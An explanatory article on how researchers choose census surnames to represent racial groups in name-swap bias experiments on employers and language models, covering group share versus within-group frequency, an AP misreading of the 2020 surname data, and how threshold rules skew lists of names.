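# Choosing surnames to represent racial groups in bias experiments

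## Name-swap tests and the census surname tables

A name-swap test changes only the name in a text, such as a job application or a question to a chatbot, and compares the responses. Economists developed these tests to detect racial discrimination by employers. Computer scientists now run them on large language models, the programs that generate text in products such as ChatGPT. If readers on average treat an application from Emily Walsh better than the same application from Lakisha Washington, the name must be the cause.

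Every name-swap test needs a list of names to represent each racial group. In the United States, many researchers take surnames from the Census Bureau's surname tables, which give the number of people with each fairly common surname and the percentage of them in each racial group. Some researchers choose surnames that belong almost exclusively to one group, while others choose the surnames that are most common in the group. These rules often produce different names, so the measured bias can depend on the list, even if the employers or language models behave the same way.

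### A résumé experiment in Boston and Chicago

Earlier American studies of hiring discrimination often sent pairs of trained actors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same job. Researchers matched each pair on height, age, dress and dialect, but critics objected that no two people are alike in everything except race. The actors also knew the purpose of the study and could unintentionally behave in ways that helped confirm the expected result. Researchers in Britain had already avoided both problems by sending written applications instead of people.

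In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan applied the written method to the American labour market. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They sent 4,870 fictitious résumés, usually four to an advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively African-American name and the other a distinctively White one. They then counted how many applicants received a phone call or e-mail inviting them to an interview.

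Résumés with White names drew a callback 9.65% of the time and résumés with African-American names 6.45%, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. At those rates, an applicant with a White name had to send about ten résumés for each callback, and an applicant with an African-American name about fifteen. A White name raised the callback rate as much as eight additional years of work experience did. The ratio of the White callback rate to the African-American rate was 1.50 in Boston and 1.49 in Chicago. Better credentials also helped White applicants more. Their callback rate rose from 8.50% with a weaker résumé to 10.79% with a stronger one, whereas the rate for African-American names rose only from 6.19% to 6.70%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

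Bertrand and Mullainathan chose first names carefully. They used the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 to find the names with the highest ratio of frequency in one racial group to frequency in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they would assume for each name, with 30 respondents per name. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively African-American in the birth records but failed this check because many respondents did not perceive them that way. They covered surnames only in a footnote. The White applicants had surnames such as Baker, Murphy, O'Brien and Walsh, and the African-American applicants had the surnames Jackson, Jones, Robinson, Washington or Williams.

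The experiment measured the response to names, which Bertrand and Mullainathan said is not quite the same as the response to race. Some employers may not have noticed the name or recognised it as a sign of race. The results also do not represent the average African-American applicant, who may not have such a distinctive name, although the first names in the study were fairly common among African-Americans.

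### From employers to language models

The same experiment costs very little with a language model. The researcher writes one prompt, inserts different names, and can repeat the comparison thousands of times. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models released over three years on paired résumés, following the design of Bertrand and Mullainathan and of a later field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters at 108 large American companies. Only one of the fourteen favoured White-coded names.

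*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several other studies, whose results differ. One found that, across 42 prompt templates, models gave less advantageous advice about people whose names suggested a racial minority or a woman, and the least advantageous about Black women. In another, Vohra and Ravikiran tested hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. None of the 36 comparisons they had fixed in advance remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Whether they asked the model to rate or rank applicants affected the results about as much as the demographic differences did, so the choice of names deserves the same scrutiny as other design choices.

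Some of these experiments use full names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tested résumé screening with 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. It added surnames from the 2010 census table that were common and strongly associated with one racial group. Men and women of the same racial group shared a surname, so only the first name signalled gender.

Other experiments leave out the first name. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had language models play the participants in classic experiments on people. Each simulated participant had a title and a surname, as in "Ms. Chen". The surnames again came from the 2010 census, 100 for each of five racial groups, and pairing each with "Mr." and "Ms." made 1,000 names. The researchers used these names mainly to make the participants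 diverse, but the format is equally convenient for a name-swap test.

In a prompt about Ms. Chen, the title indicates gender and the surname is the only cue to race. Race is harder to signal this way than in the 2004 résumé experiment, where an employer who read "Lakisha Jones" could learn little about race from "Jones" but still draw a conclusion from "Lakisha". With only a title and surname, the choice of surnames entirely determines how clearly the text signals a group. Researchers could choose surnames by intuition, but the census table gives them the national share of people named Jones who are Black. First names had no comparable national table for most of this period, which is partly why researchers turned to birth certificates, voter files and mortgage applications.

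### What the table contains

Most of these experiments use the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census*, a file with one row for each of 162,253 surnames. *census_surnames* (2019), the documentation for a software package that includes the file, describes the file's eleven columns. NameCensus' *Smith Last Name Popularity, Meaning and Origin*, a page on a website that republishes census data, reproduces the row for Smith, the most common surname in the country.

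| Column | Meaning | Smith, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| name | Surname, in capitals | SMITH |
| rank | Position by number of bearers | 1 |
| count | Number of bearers | 2,442,977 |
| prop100k | Bearers per 100,000 people | 828.19 |
| cum_prop100k | The same figure for this surname and all more common ones together | 828.19 |
| pctwhite | % White, not Hispanic | 70.90 |
| pctblack | % Black, not Hispanic | 23.11 |
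| pctapi | % Asian or Pacific Islander, not Hispanic | 0.50 |
| pctaian | % American Indian or Alaska Native, not Hispanic | 0.89 |
| pct2prace | % of two or more races, not Hispanic | 2.19 |
| pcthispanic | % Hispanic, of any race | 2.40 |

The last six columns matter most for choosing names. Each gives a group share, the proportion of a surname's bearers who belong to a given group. In 2010, 70.90% of people named Smith were White (about 1.73 million) and 23.11% were Black (about 565,000). One can also use these counts to calculate a different figure, the proportion of all Black Americans who are named Smith.

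The per-100,000 column is based only on people whose census records contain a usable name. Since 2,442,977 people amount to 828.19 in every 100,000, the total must be about 295 million, which is less than the population of the United States in 2010. *Demographic Aspects of Surnames from Census 2000* (Word, Coleman and colleagues, 2007) describes how the Bureau prepared the previous file. Software read the handwritten forms, and the Bureau then discarded invalid entries and corrected likely errors. For instance, it changed "Snith" to Smith if someone else in the household was named Smith. It also removed spaces and hyphens, so Lopez-Garcia became the single surname LOPEZGARCIA, separate from both Lopez and Garcia. About 270 million records remained, or 96% of the people counted in the census.

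The Census Bureau puts anyone who reports Hispanic origin in the Hispanic column, whatever their race, and divides everyone else among the other five columns. A Black woman from a Dominican family who reports Hispanic origin therefore adds to her surname's Hispanic percentage, not its Black percentage. The table has no column for "Some Other Race", although about 18.5 million people chose that answer in 2000, alone or with another race. The Bureau deleted the answer and, where a person had given no other race, copied the race of another respondent who had answered the Hispanic origin question the same way. Most of these people were Hispanic and belonged in the Hispanic column anyway, so the substitution probably changed few percentages by much.

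The racial data come from answers on the census form, which one person may fill in for everyone at an address, and the Bureau does not infer race from names. The table therefore gives the racial makeup of the people who have each surname, but not the race that an employer or a language model associates with it. A surname may also suggest social class or country of origin.

### Rare surnames and missing cells

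The Bureau publishes a surname only if at least 100 people bear it, because listing rarer names could reveal the race of identifiable people. In 2000 it found 6.2 million different surnames and published 151,671 of them, about 2.4%, which covered 89.8% of people with a valid name. Around four million surnames had a single bearer, but Word and colleagues point out that many of those were scanning errors or full names written in the surname space. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017) reports a similar pattern for 2010, with about 6.3 million surnames, 62% of which occurred only once.

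Some published rows have gaps too. In the 2000 file, the Bureau replaced any cell that stood for one to four people with "(S)". It also withheld percentages in the 2010 file where confidentiality required it. The remaining percentages may therefore not add up to 100. A simple repair is to divide the missing percentage equally among the withheld cells. Under the 2000 rule, two withheld cells represent between two and eight people. For a surname with 100 bearers, that is 2% to 8% of the row, enough to move the surname above or below a cut-off such as 90%. For a surname with 10,000 bearers, it is less than 0.1%. Researchers who use only common surnames can safely ignore the gaps, but they matter in a search of the whole file for the most exclusive surnames.

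### The 2020 file

In April 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau released *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*. It lists 156,621 surnames, 5,632 fewer than the equivalent 2010 file, even though Newsday reported that the number of different surnames in the census had risen to 7.8 million. The Bureau revised its methods between the two censuses, so a rare surname may have dropped off the list because of those changes or because fewer people had it.

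The release also covers first names for the first time since 1990, listing 53,615 with counts by sex and by race and Hispanic origin. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), the files contain no combinations of first and last names. A researcher can look up Lakisha and Washington separately, but the tables do not show how many people are named Lakisha Washington or what proportion of them are Black.

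Lists from 2010 are also starting to age. The top of the ranking hardly changed, with Rodriguez overtaking Davis for eighth place, but there was more movement lower down. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026), all but one of the fastest-growing surnames among the top 1,000 were predominantly Asian. The exception was Ali. A list of Asian surnames ranked by 2010 counts may therefore be somewhat out of date.

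For 2020 the Bureau also changed how it protects confidentiality. It now adds random noise to the counts using differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much anyone can learn about a single person from the published figures. The noise can push a small count below zero. If two Asian people have a surname and the random draw is minus five, the count becomes minus three. The Bureau offers one version of the tables without the negative numbers and another, intended for research, that keeps them. The research version is better for adding up or averaging many small cells, because removing the negative errors while keeping the positive ones makes the total too high. PRB's *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census*, a guide from a population research organisation, warns that very small counts may be noisy but judges the noise in the census as a whole to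 be no larger than other errors, such as missed households. The noise should make little difference to the percentages for a surname with tens of thousands of bearers.

Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, calculate that the 2020 surname file covers 298.9 million of 331.4 million people, or 90.2%. They compared it with voter registers in North Carolina and Florida, where voters state their own race. Between 16% and 18% of Asian voters had a surname that was not in the file, as did 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters and 6% to 11% of White voters. Many surnames in immigrant communities are too rare nationally to meet the file's minimum of 100 occurrences. The imbalance is much smaller in the national totals. Hispanic people make up 18.0% of those with a listed surname and 18.7% of the population, and for Asian people the figures are 6.2%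 and 5.9%.

Dasanaike and Imai were interested in the missing surnames because of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that estimates a person's race from their surname and place of residence. BISG takes each racial group's share of people with that surname from the census table and uses Bayes' rule to combine these shares with the racial composition of the neighbourhood. Health researchers, political scientists and financial regulators use the results to measure disparities where records do not include race. If an Asian voter's surname is not in the table, BISG has to rely on the neighbourhood alone, but an experimenter choosing names as stimuli can pick another one.

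## Two probabilities that are easily confused

In 2010, 23.11% of Americans named Smith were Black, while about 1.6% of Black Americans were named Smith. The first percentage is the group share from the census table, written P(race | surname). The second is a within-group frequency, the proportion of a group's members who have a particular surname, written P(surname | race). The vertical bar means "given", and whatever is to its right is already known.

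The census data can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each surname, a column for each racial group and a number of people in each cell. Both probabilities start from the same cell, here the number of Black people named Smith. The group share is that number divided by the row total, which is everyone named Smith. The within-group frequency is that number divided by the column total, which is every Black person. The group shares of one surname therefore add up to 100% across the groups, and the within-group frequencies of one group add up to 100% across all surnames.

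The 2010 file contains the row percentages, so researchers see group share first. For 2020, as NameCensus' *Jefferson* explains, the Bureau published counts by race instead. Researchers can calculate either probability from these counts with one division.

The U.S. Census Bureau used both measures when it announced the 2020 names. It called Garcia a "predominantly" Hispanic surname because 91% of people named Garcia are Hispanic, which is a group share. In an article published the same day, it also reported that the ten most common surnames among Hispanic people cover 14.2% of them, while the ten most common among people who reported only White cover 4.4%. Both figures are sums of within-group frequencies.

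### Converting one into the other

Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities. Consider the proportion of the whole population who are both Black and named Smith. One way to calculate it is to take the proportion of people named Smith and multiply by the proportion of Smiths who are Black. Another is to take the proportion of people who are Black and multiply by the proportion of Black people named Smith. Both products describe the same people, so they must be equal:

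P(surname) × P(race | surname) = P(race) × P(surname | race)

Dividing both sides by P(race) gives the within-group frequency:

P(surname | race) = P(race | surname) × P(surname) / P(race)

Dividing by P(surname) instead gives the group share:

P(race | surname) = P(surname | race) × P(race) / P(surname)

The census table gives P(race | surname) in its percentage columns and P(surname) in its per-100,000 column. The remaining term, P(race), is the group's share of the whole population, called the base rate. MyNameStats' *Last Name JEFFERSON* puts the Black base rate at 12.3%.

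About 1.56% of Black people have the surname Smith (0.2311 × 0.0082819 / 0.123). NameCensus' *Washington last name popularity, history, and meaning* lists 177,386 people named Washington in 2010, or 60.14 per 100,000 people, and 87.53% of them were Black. The same calculation gives about 0.43% of Black people with that surname (0.8753 × 0.0006014 / 0.123).

| 2010 census | Smith | Washington |
|---|---|---|
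| Bearers | 2,442,977 | 177,386 |
| Group share, Black | 23.11% | 87.53% |
| Black bearers | 564,572 | 155,266 |
| Bearers per million people | 8,282 | 601 |
| Black bearers per million people | 1,914 | 526 |
| Within-group frequency, Black | 1.56% | 0.43% |

A person named Washington was 3.8 times as likely to be Black as a person named Smith. But Smith was 13.8 times as common a surname, so 3.6 times as many Black people were named Smith as Washington.

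The two within-group frequencies are approximate because the base rate of 12.3% refers to the general population, while the surname table covers only people with a usable name. Their ratio is unaffected because both calculations divide by the same base rate. A researcher who wants to rank surnames by within-group frequency can therefore sort them by the number of bearers in the group, without using Bayes' rule.

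The base rate does matter when comparing groups. With the White base rate of 63.9% from the same page, about 0.92% of White people were named Smith, a smaller proportion than among Black people. Most Smiths were still White because the country had about five times as many White people as Black people. Dividing one within-group frequency by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how typical a surname is of one group compared with another.

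### The Associated Press error of April 2026

On 14 April 2026, the day the Bureau released the 2020 names, the Associated Press (AP) published *Asian surnames have been the fastest-growing in the US*. AP reported that the most common surnames among people who identified only as African American and not as Hispanic were Pierre, Washington, Jefferson, Mohamed and Booker. It later deleted this passage and similar lists for Asian, White and Native American people. In a note at the end of the corrected story, AP wrote that the earlier version had "included misinterpreted data about the most common last names among various ethnic groups".

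AP did not explain the misinterpretation. The likeliest explanation, inferred here from the census tables, is that someone read a ranking by group share as a ranking by number of people. NameCensus has ranked surnames by their number of Black bearers in 2010, and AP's five names are far from the top:

| Surname | Black bearers, 2010 | Rank by Black bearers | Group share, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
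| Williams | 774,920 | 1 | 47.68% |
| Johnson | 669,333 | 2 | 34.63% |
| Smith | 564,572 | 3 | 23.11% |
| Washington | 155,266 | 19 | 87.53% |
| Jefferson | 40,965 | 108 | 74.24% |
| Pierre | 29,416 | 151 | 86.74% |
| Booker | 24,027 | 192 | 65.22% |
| Mohamed | 18,350 | 255 | 65.60% |

AP's five surnames together had about 268,000 Black bearers, fewer than half as many as Smith alone. But more than 65% of the people with each of those five surnames were Black, compared with less than 50% for each of the three most common surnames.

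The order of the names also fits this explanation. AP listed Pierre first, then Washington, then Jefferson, which is their order by Black share in 2020. NameCensus' *Pierre* gives a share of 86.2% for Pierre, and HowManyOfMe's *How Common Is the Last Name Washington?* gives 83.58% for Washington. Jefferson's share was 71.6%. In 2010, Washington's share had been slightly higher than Pierre's. Ranked by number of Black bearers in 2020, Washington would have come first, with about 144,000, against 38,387 for Jefferson and 33,639 for Pierre.

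However, a ranking of every surname in the file would have produced different names. In 2010, 90.49% of people named Smalls were Black, a higher share than for any of AP's five names, but Smalls was only the 2,888th most common surname. AP's list makes more sense as a ranking of the 1,000 most common surnames. Pierre rose from 1,026th in 2010 to 876th in 2020, so it would have been a new entry. Mohamed was 1,257th in 2010 and must also have risen into the top 1,000 if this explanation is right.

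The Bureau had published a similar ranking earlier, for the 2000 census. Word and colleagues took the 1,000 most common surnames and listed, for each racial group, the ten with the largest share of bearers in that group. Washington, Jefferson and Booker were the first three names on the Black list. The table's title described these as the "last names with greatest likelihood" by group, which a reader could easily take to mean the names a member of the group is most likely to have. Word and colleagues warned, though, that a surname dominated by one group is not necessarily common.

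AP's other lists have the same pattern. The Native American one was John, Lowery, Hunt, Sampson and Jacobs. The last four were the top four on the equivalent list for 2000, in the same order, although only 4.4% of people named Lowery and 3.9% of people named Hunt were American Indian or Alaska Native. Those percentages were high enough to top the list because hardly any Native American surname is common enough nationally to be in the top 1,000. About 1,800 Native Americans were named Lowery in 2000, whereas about 21,700 were named Smith in 2010. AP's Asian list included Vang but not Nguyen, even though the 2000 census counted 310,125 people named Nguyen, 95.9% of them Asian or Pacific Islander, and only 32,333 named Vang.

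Fifteen years earlier, an AP reporter had distinguished the two measures. In ABC7 New York's *The 'blackest name' in America?* (2011), Jesse Washington reported, using 2000 census data, that the surname Washington had a far higher percentage of Black bearers than any other common surname. He added that Williams was the most common surname among Black people, with 716,704 Black bearers compared with 146,520 for Washington.

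### Two meanings of "posterior probability"

Technical papers are less likely to confuse the two probabilities, but they use the same terms for different probabilities. Bayes' rule starts with a prior probability for each possible answer, before the evidence is seen. It multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the probability of seeing the evidence if that answer were true, then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities. Which quantity gets which label depends on what the researcher treats as unknown.

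In race prediction, the surname is evidence about a person's unknown race. If a researcher knows only that someone lives in the United States, the probability that the person is Black is the base rate, 12.3%. Learning that the surname is Washington raises the probability to 87.53%. This figure is the group share, which is the posterior probability here, while the within-group frequency is the likelihood.

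Most race prediction also uses place of residence, which makes the group share only an intermediate step. *Racial Disparities in Debt Collection* (2019), which uses BISG, treats the group share as the prior and updates it with the proportion of each racial group who live in the person's postal area. It uses "posterior" only for the result, the probability of race given both surname and place. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) also uses "posterior" only for this result, and Dasanaike and Imai likewise call P(race | surname) a prior.

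The calculation can also run in the other order. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, starts with the racial composition of the neighbourhood as the prior and updates it with the within-group frequency of the surname. Both versions assume that surname and place are independent within each racial group, so that, for example, Black people named Smith live in the same places as other Black people. Under that assumption the posterior is proportional to a product of three terms:

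P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race) × P(surname | race) × P(place | race)

Multiplying the first two terms and rescaling gives the group share, and doing the same with the first and third gives the racial composition of the neighbourhood. Either can serve as the prior without changing the final answer.

The second step can move the estimate a long way. Suppose a Black American is ten times as likely to live in a certain neighbourhood as an American of any other group. Of all people named Smith, 23.11% are Black. Multiplying that share by ten gives 231.1, against 76.89 for everyone else, so the probability that a Smith in this neighbourhood is Black is 231.1 / (231.1 + 76.89), or about 75%. The 23% prior and the 75% posterior are both probabilities of race given a surname, so even within race prediction the word "posterior" needs a note on what evidence it includes.

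Researchers who choose names for an experiment can instead take the race as given and calculate how probable each surname is. Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024) did this in *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game* to choose surnames for each of five racial groups. They asked language models to predict how much money one player would invest in another, and identified the players only by a title and a surname. In their version of Bayes' rule, the prior is the surname's frequency in the whole population, the likelihood is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and the posterior is the surname's frequency within the group.

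Based on the 2010 figures, the probability that a randomly chosen American is named Smith is 0.83%. Learning that the person is Black raises it to 1.56%. For Washington, it rises from 0.06% to 0.43%. These are ordinary Bayesian updates, and they use the same counts as predicting race from surname.

| Task | Unknown | Group share | Within-group frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting race from surname alone | Race | Posterior | Likelihood |
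| Predicting race from surname and place, surname first | Race | Prior | Already included in the prior |
| Predicting race from surname and place, place first | Race | Not used directly | Likelihood |
| Choosing surnames for a given race, as in Wei and colleagues | Surname | Likelihood | Posterior |

Each of these usages is correct for its own task, but a paper that says only that its surnames were "ranked by posterior probability" is ambiguous. Washington ranks above Williams as a Black surname by P(race | surname), while Williams ranks first and Washington 19th by P(surname | race). Describing the method as Bayesian does not resolve the ambiguity, since Bayes' rule can produce both rankings. The two lists have few names in common, so a methods section needs to state which probability it used.

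## Choosing surnames by the share of bearers in the group

Ranking surnames by group share puts the names most exclusive to a group first. Few researchers use this ranking alone, because very rare names fill the top. Researchers usually apply a threshold rule instead, choosing the most common surnames among those whose group share reaches a cut-off, such as 90%.

Plenty of surnames pass. Carolina Demography (2016), a research group at the University of North Carolina, quotes Joshua Comenetz of the Census Bureau, who wrote that in many cases more than 90% of the people with a surname belong to one racial or ethnic group. But some groups have many common surnames of this kind and others have none. The difference is clear in the rankings that Word and colleagues made of the 1,000 most common surnames of 2000. The first and tenth names for each group were:

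| Group | Highest group share | Tenth-highest group share |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | Zhang, 98.2% | Tran, 95.6% |
| White | Yoder, 98.1% | Haas, 96.7% |
| Hispanic | Barajas, 96.0% | Vazquez, 94.5% |
| Black | Washington, 89.9% | Joseph, 48.8% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | Lowery, 4.4% | Proctor, 2.3% |

With a 90% cut-off, a researcher could choose among common surnames for the first three groups. No surname in the top 1,000 met the cut-off for the other two, so the researcher would have to search among rarer names.

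### The lists of Aher, Arriaga and Kalai

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai used this rule, with a cut-off of 90%, to choose 100 surnames for each of five racial groups. They wanted diverse simulated participants and were not auditing the models for racial bias. They compared men and women in one experiment but did not compare racial groups, so their conclusions depend little on how well each list represents its group.

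A researcher who reused the lists in a name-swap test would need to consider which names they contain, because a language model may respond to individual names. One of the experiments simulated the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In the largest model tested on this game, some pairs of names consistently produced more acceptances than others. Across pairs, acceptance rates at different offers from $1 to $4 had a correlation above 0.9.

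For another experiment, a simulation of Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai used only the first ten surnames from each list:

| Group | First ten surnames |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | Garcia, Rodriguez, Martinez, Hernandez, Lopez, Gonzalez, Perez, Sanchez, Ramirez, Torres |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | Nguyen, Kim, Patel, Tran, Chen, Li, Le, Wang, Yang, Pham |
| White | Olson, Snyder, Wagner, Meyer, Schmidt, Ryan, Hansen, Hoffman, Johnston, Larson |
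| Black | Smalls, Jeanbaptiste, Diallo, Kamara, Pierrelouis, Gadson, Jeanlouis, Bah, Desir, Mensah |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | Begay, Yazzie, Benally, Tsosie, Nez, Begaye, Etsitty, Becenti, Yellowhair, Manygoats |

The ten names on the Hispanic list are almost certainly the ten most common Hispanic surnames, which 16% of Hispanic people had in 2010, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. About 58,600 Black Americans, or 0.16%, had one of the ten names on the Black list. The same rule, applied to the same file, produced a Hispanic list that covers a hundred times as large a share of its group as the Black list does.

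Most names on the Black list are immigrant surnames. In a rough sort by language, about 55 of the 100 are African, from countries such as Senegal, Sierra Leone, Ghana, Nigeria and Ethiopia. About 26 more are French names common among Haitians. Most of the remaining 19 are long-established African American surnames, including Smalls, Gadson, Boykins and Mayweather. Several of these, such as Manigault and Prioleau, come from the South Carolina coast. The list contains none of the 400 surnames with the most Black bearers.

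All ten Native American surnames in the table are Navajo. Further down, the list includes names from other nations, such as Twobulls and Whiteplume, but it omits Native Americans with English surnames, including most of the Lumbee of North Carolina, among whom Lowery and Hunt are common. It also has fewer independent names than entries, because some entries are spellings of the same surname, such as Begay and Begaye, Benally and Benallie, and Etsitty, Etcitty and Atcitty.

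The White list leans towards German, Scandinavian and Irish names. None of the country's 50 most common surnames could have appeared on such a list in 2000, when the highest White share among them was 85.8%, for Miller. Some of the best-known Irish surnames do not qualify either. In 2010, 16.22% of people named Kelly and 11.53% of people named Murphy were Black, compared with 3.02% of people named Ryan, which does qualify.

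The Asian list is closer to the population, with Nguyen, Kim and Patel at the top, but it contains no Japanese surnames and none of the Spanish surnames that many Filipino Americans have. Lee is missing because so many White and Black people share it. Singh is also missing, probably because of how people answered the race question. In 2000, 15.3% of people named Singh reported two or more races, compared with 5.8% of people named Patel. At least seven of the 100 names, including Vang, Xiong and Moua, belong to the Hmong, a small group who came mainly from Laos.

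### Why exclusive surnames come from subgroups

A surname remains exclusive to a group only if no other group had it to begin with and few outsiders acquire it by descent, marriage or adoption. This is most likely when the bearers arrived recently, live and marry mostly among themselves, or speak a language that few other Americans speak. Diallo and Mensah are exclusive because most families with these names came from West Africa within the last few generations. Yoder has been in the country far longer, but it is common among the Amish and Mennonites, many of whom marry within their communities. The Navajo have a distinct language and are concentrated in one region, which helps keep their surnames exclusive.

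Most Black families who have been in the United States since slavery have English, Scottish or Welsh surnames that many White families also have. Requiring surnames to be exclusive to one group excludes most of these Black families. It also excludes White families with those surnames, so Olson heads the White list instead of Smith. The rule does little harm for Hispanic people because their typical surnames are also distinctive. Comenetz told the U.S. Census Bureau that the most common predominantly Hispanic names "have one language origin".

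A single cut-off is also much harder for a small group's surnames to meet. At a cut-off of 90%, a surname must have nine bearers inside the group for each one outside. White people already outnumber everyone else by about 1.8 to 1, so a surname reaches that ratio if it is five times as frequent among White people as among others. For Black people, who made up 12.3% of the population, the surname has to be 64 times as frequent, and for Native Americans, at about 0.7%, nearly 1,300 times. In practice, the only surnames from small groups that meet the cut-off come from a separate language or a close community.

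The Census Bureau adds to the skew on the Black list by removing hyphens, which turns Jean-Baptiste into the single surname JEANBAPTISTE. In 2010, 70.28% of people surnamed Jean and 74.30% of people surnamed Baptiste were Black, so neither surname qualifies, but JEANBAPTISTE does, at 94.04%. Similarly, Pierre (86.74%) and Louis (65.50%) don't qualify, but PIERRELOUIS does, at 93.17%. Six of the 100 Black surnames begin with "Jean". An experimenter who copies them from the file should restore the hyphen, because "Ms. Jeanbaptiste" on a résumé could look like a typing error.

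These subgroups complicate any comparison between the lists. If a language model gives Ms. Diallo different advice from Ms. Olson, it may be responding to race, to signs of recent immigration, or to both. The test would detect a difference between the two names, but the result would be weak evidence of how the model treats a Black woman named Ms. Williams. Wei and colleagues criticised the threshold rule on similar grounds.

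### Moving the cut-off

The obvious remedy is to lower the 90% cut-off. Washington, the best-known predominantly Black surname, falls short of it by about two and a half percentage points. It has more than fourteen times as many bearers as Smalls and would otherwise have led the list. The shortfall was a tenth of a point in 2000 and more than six points by 2020.

Whether Washington passes a 90% rule depends on which racial categories the researcher keeps. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, used the same 2010 file to infer the race of scientific authors. They removed the columns for Native Americans and for people of two or more races, then rescaled the other four to add up to 100%. This raised Washington's Black share to 91.6%.

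The next table shows how different cut-offs affect the selection of Black surnames from the 2010 file. It includes only surnames with more than 3,100 Black bearers. Coverage is the share of the roughly 36.3 million Black people whose census records had a usable name. Each row includes the surnames in the rows above it.

| Minimum group share | Qualifying surnames | Most common additions | Black bearers | Proportion of Black Americans |
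|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | Smalls, Jeanbaptiste, Diallo | 70,000 | 0.2% |
| 80% | 40 | Washington, Pierre, Muhammad | 397,000 | 1.1% |
| 70% | 84 | Jefferson, Alston, Battle | 733,000 | 2.0% |
| 50% | 193 | Jackson, Banks, Joseph | 2,005,000 | 5.5% |

Rarer surnames would add something to every row, and at 90% an upper limit can be calculated. The other 87 names on the list of Aher, Arriaga and Kalai each had at most about 3,100 Black bearers, so all 100 together had fewer than 340,000. That is less than 1% of Black Americans, and less than half the number of Black Americans named Williams.

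Lowering the cut-off from 90% to 80% changes the kinds of names on the list more than it changes the list's coverage. The ten most common qualifying surnames become Washington, Pierre, Muhammad, Ruffin, Hairston, Smalls, Stallworth, Jeanbaptiste, Etienne and McKoy. Three of these are French names common among Haitians and none comes from a West African language, whereas eight of the first ten at 90% were Haitian or West African. Much of the gain in coverage comes from Washington, which accounts for 39% of the Black bearers in the 80% row.

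With a cut-off of 70% Black bearers, 84 surnames qualify, but together they have fewer Black bearers than Williams alone. Even a cut-off of 50% excludes the five surnames with the most Black bearers (Williams, Johnson, Smith, Jones and Brown), which 8.5% of Black Americans have. No cut-off makes the list both exclusive and typical of Black Americans, because most of them do not have an exclusive surname.

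A fixed cut-off also separates surnames with almost the same share of bearers in the group. Desir qualifies at 90.19% and Gadson at 90.21%. Abdi, a Somali surname, fails at 89.70%, although it was more common than either and would have been fourth on the list. Broadnax (88.84%), Cooks (88.79%) and Merriweather (88.52%) miss by slightly more. These three are well-established African American surnames and would have been near the top of the list. A researcher can check for this problem by repeating the experiment with a list based on a slightly different cut-off.

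### Why rare surnames are unreliable

The second step of the threshold rule, taking the most common qualifying surnames, is meant to avoid rare names. Without it, a search for the highest group shares would mostly return surnames near the file's minimum of 100 bearers. Word and colleagues report that in 2000, 128,015 of the 151,671 published surnames (84%) had between 100 and 999 bearers, but these surnames covered only 13% of people. With so many small groups of bearers, some will consist almost entirely of one race, and a few extended families may make up an entire group.

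Group shares are also less stable for rare surnames. If 95 of a surname's 100 bearers belong to one group, the standard error, which measures how much a percentage typically varies by chance, is the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 / 100, or about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method, which suits percentages near 100, runs from about 89% to 98%, so its lower end is below the cut-off. For a surname with 10,000 bearers and the same share, the standard error is 0.2 points.

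The standard error treats the 100 people as one outcome of births, marriages, moves and census answers that could have gone slightly differently. This is not sampling error in the usual sense, because the census tries to count everyone. The standard error probably understates the uncertainty, because relatives tend to share both a surname and a race. If the 100 people lived in 25 households of four, each with one surname and one race, there would be only 25 independent observations and the standard error would double to 4.4 points.

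People also change their answers. Kozlowski and colleagues cite research by Liebler and others, which found that 6.1% of the population reported a different race or ethnicity in 2010 than in 2000. For a surname with 100 bearers, that is about six people. If all six left the group, a share of 95% would fall to 89%, although in most cases some of the changes would cancel out. The noise that the U.S. Census Bureau added to the 2020 data to protect confidentiality also makes small counts less stable, as withheld cells did in the earlier files.

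Choosing the surnames with the highest shares makes these errors worse, because it favours surnames whose share is too high by chance. Among surnames with 100 bearers and an underlying group share of 85%, about one in ten would appear in the table at 90% or more. A researcher who selected those surnames would expect at least 90% of their bearers to belong to the group, but in the next census the average would probably be closer to 85%.

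Some rare surnames are not real names. In preparing the 2000 file, Word and colleagues reviewed every surname with at least 300 occurrences and corrected misreadings such as "Haii" for Hall, but there were too many less frequent names to review. Errors may survive among common names too. The 2010 file lists 86,240 people named Hail, of whom 21.60% were Black, almost the same share as for Hall (21.59%). This suggests that many of them are Halls whose name the scanning software misread.

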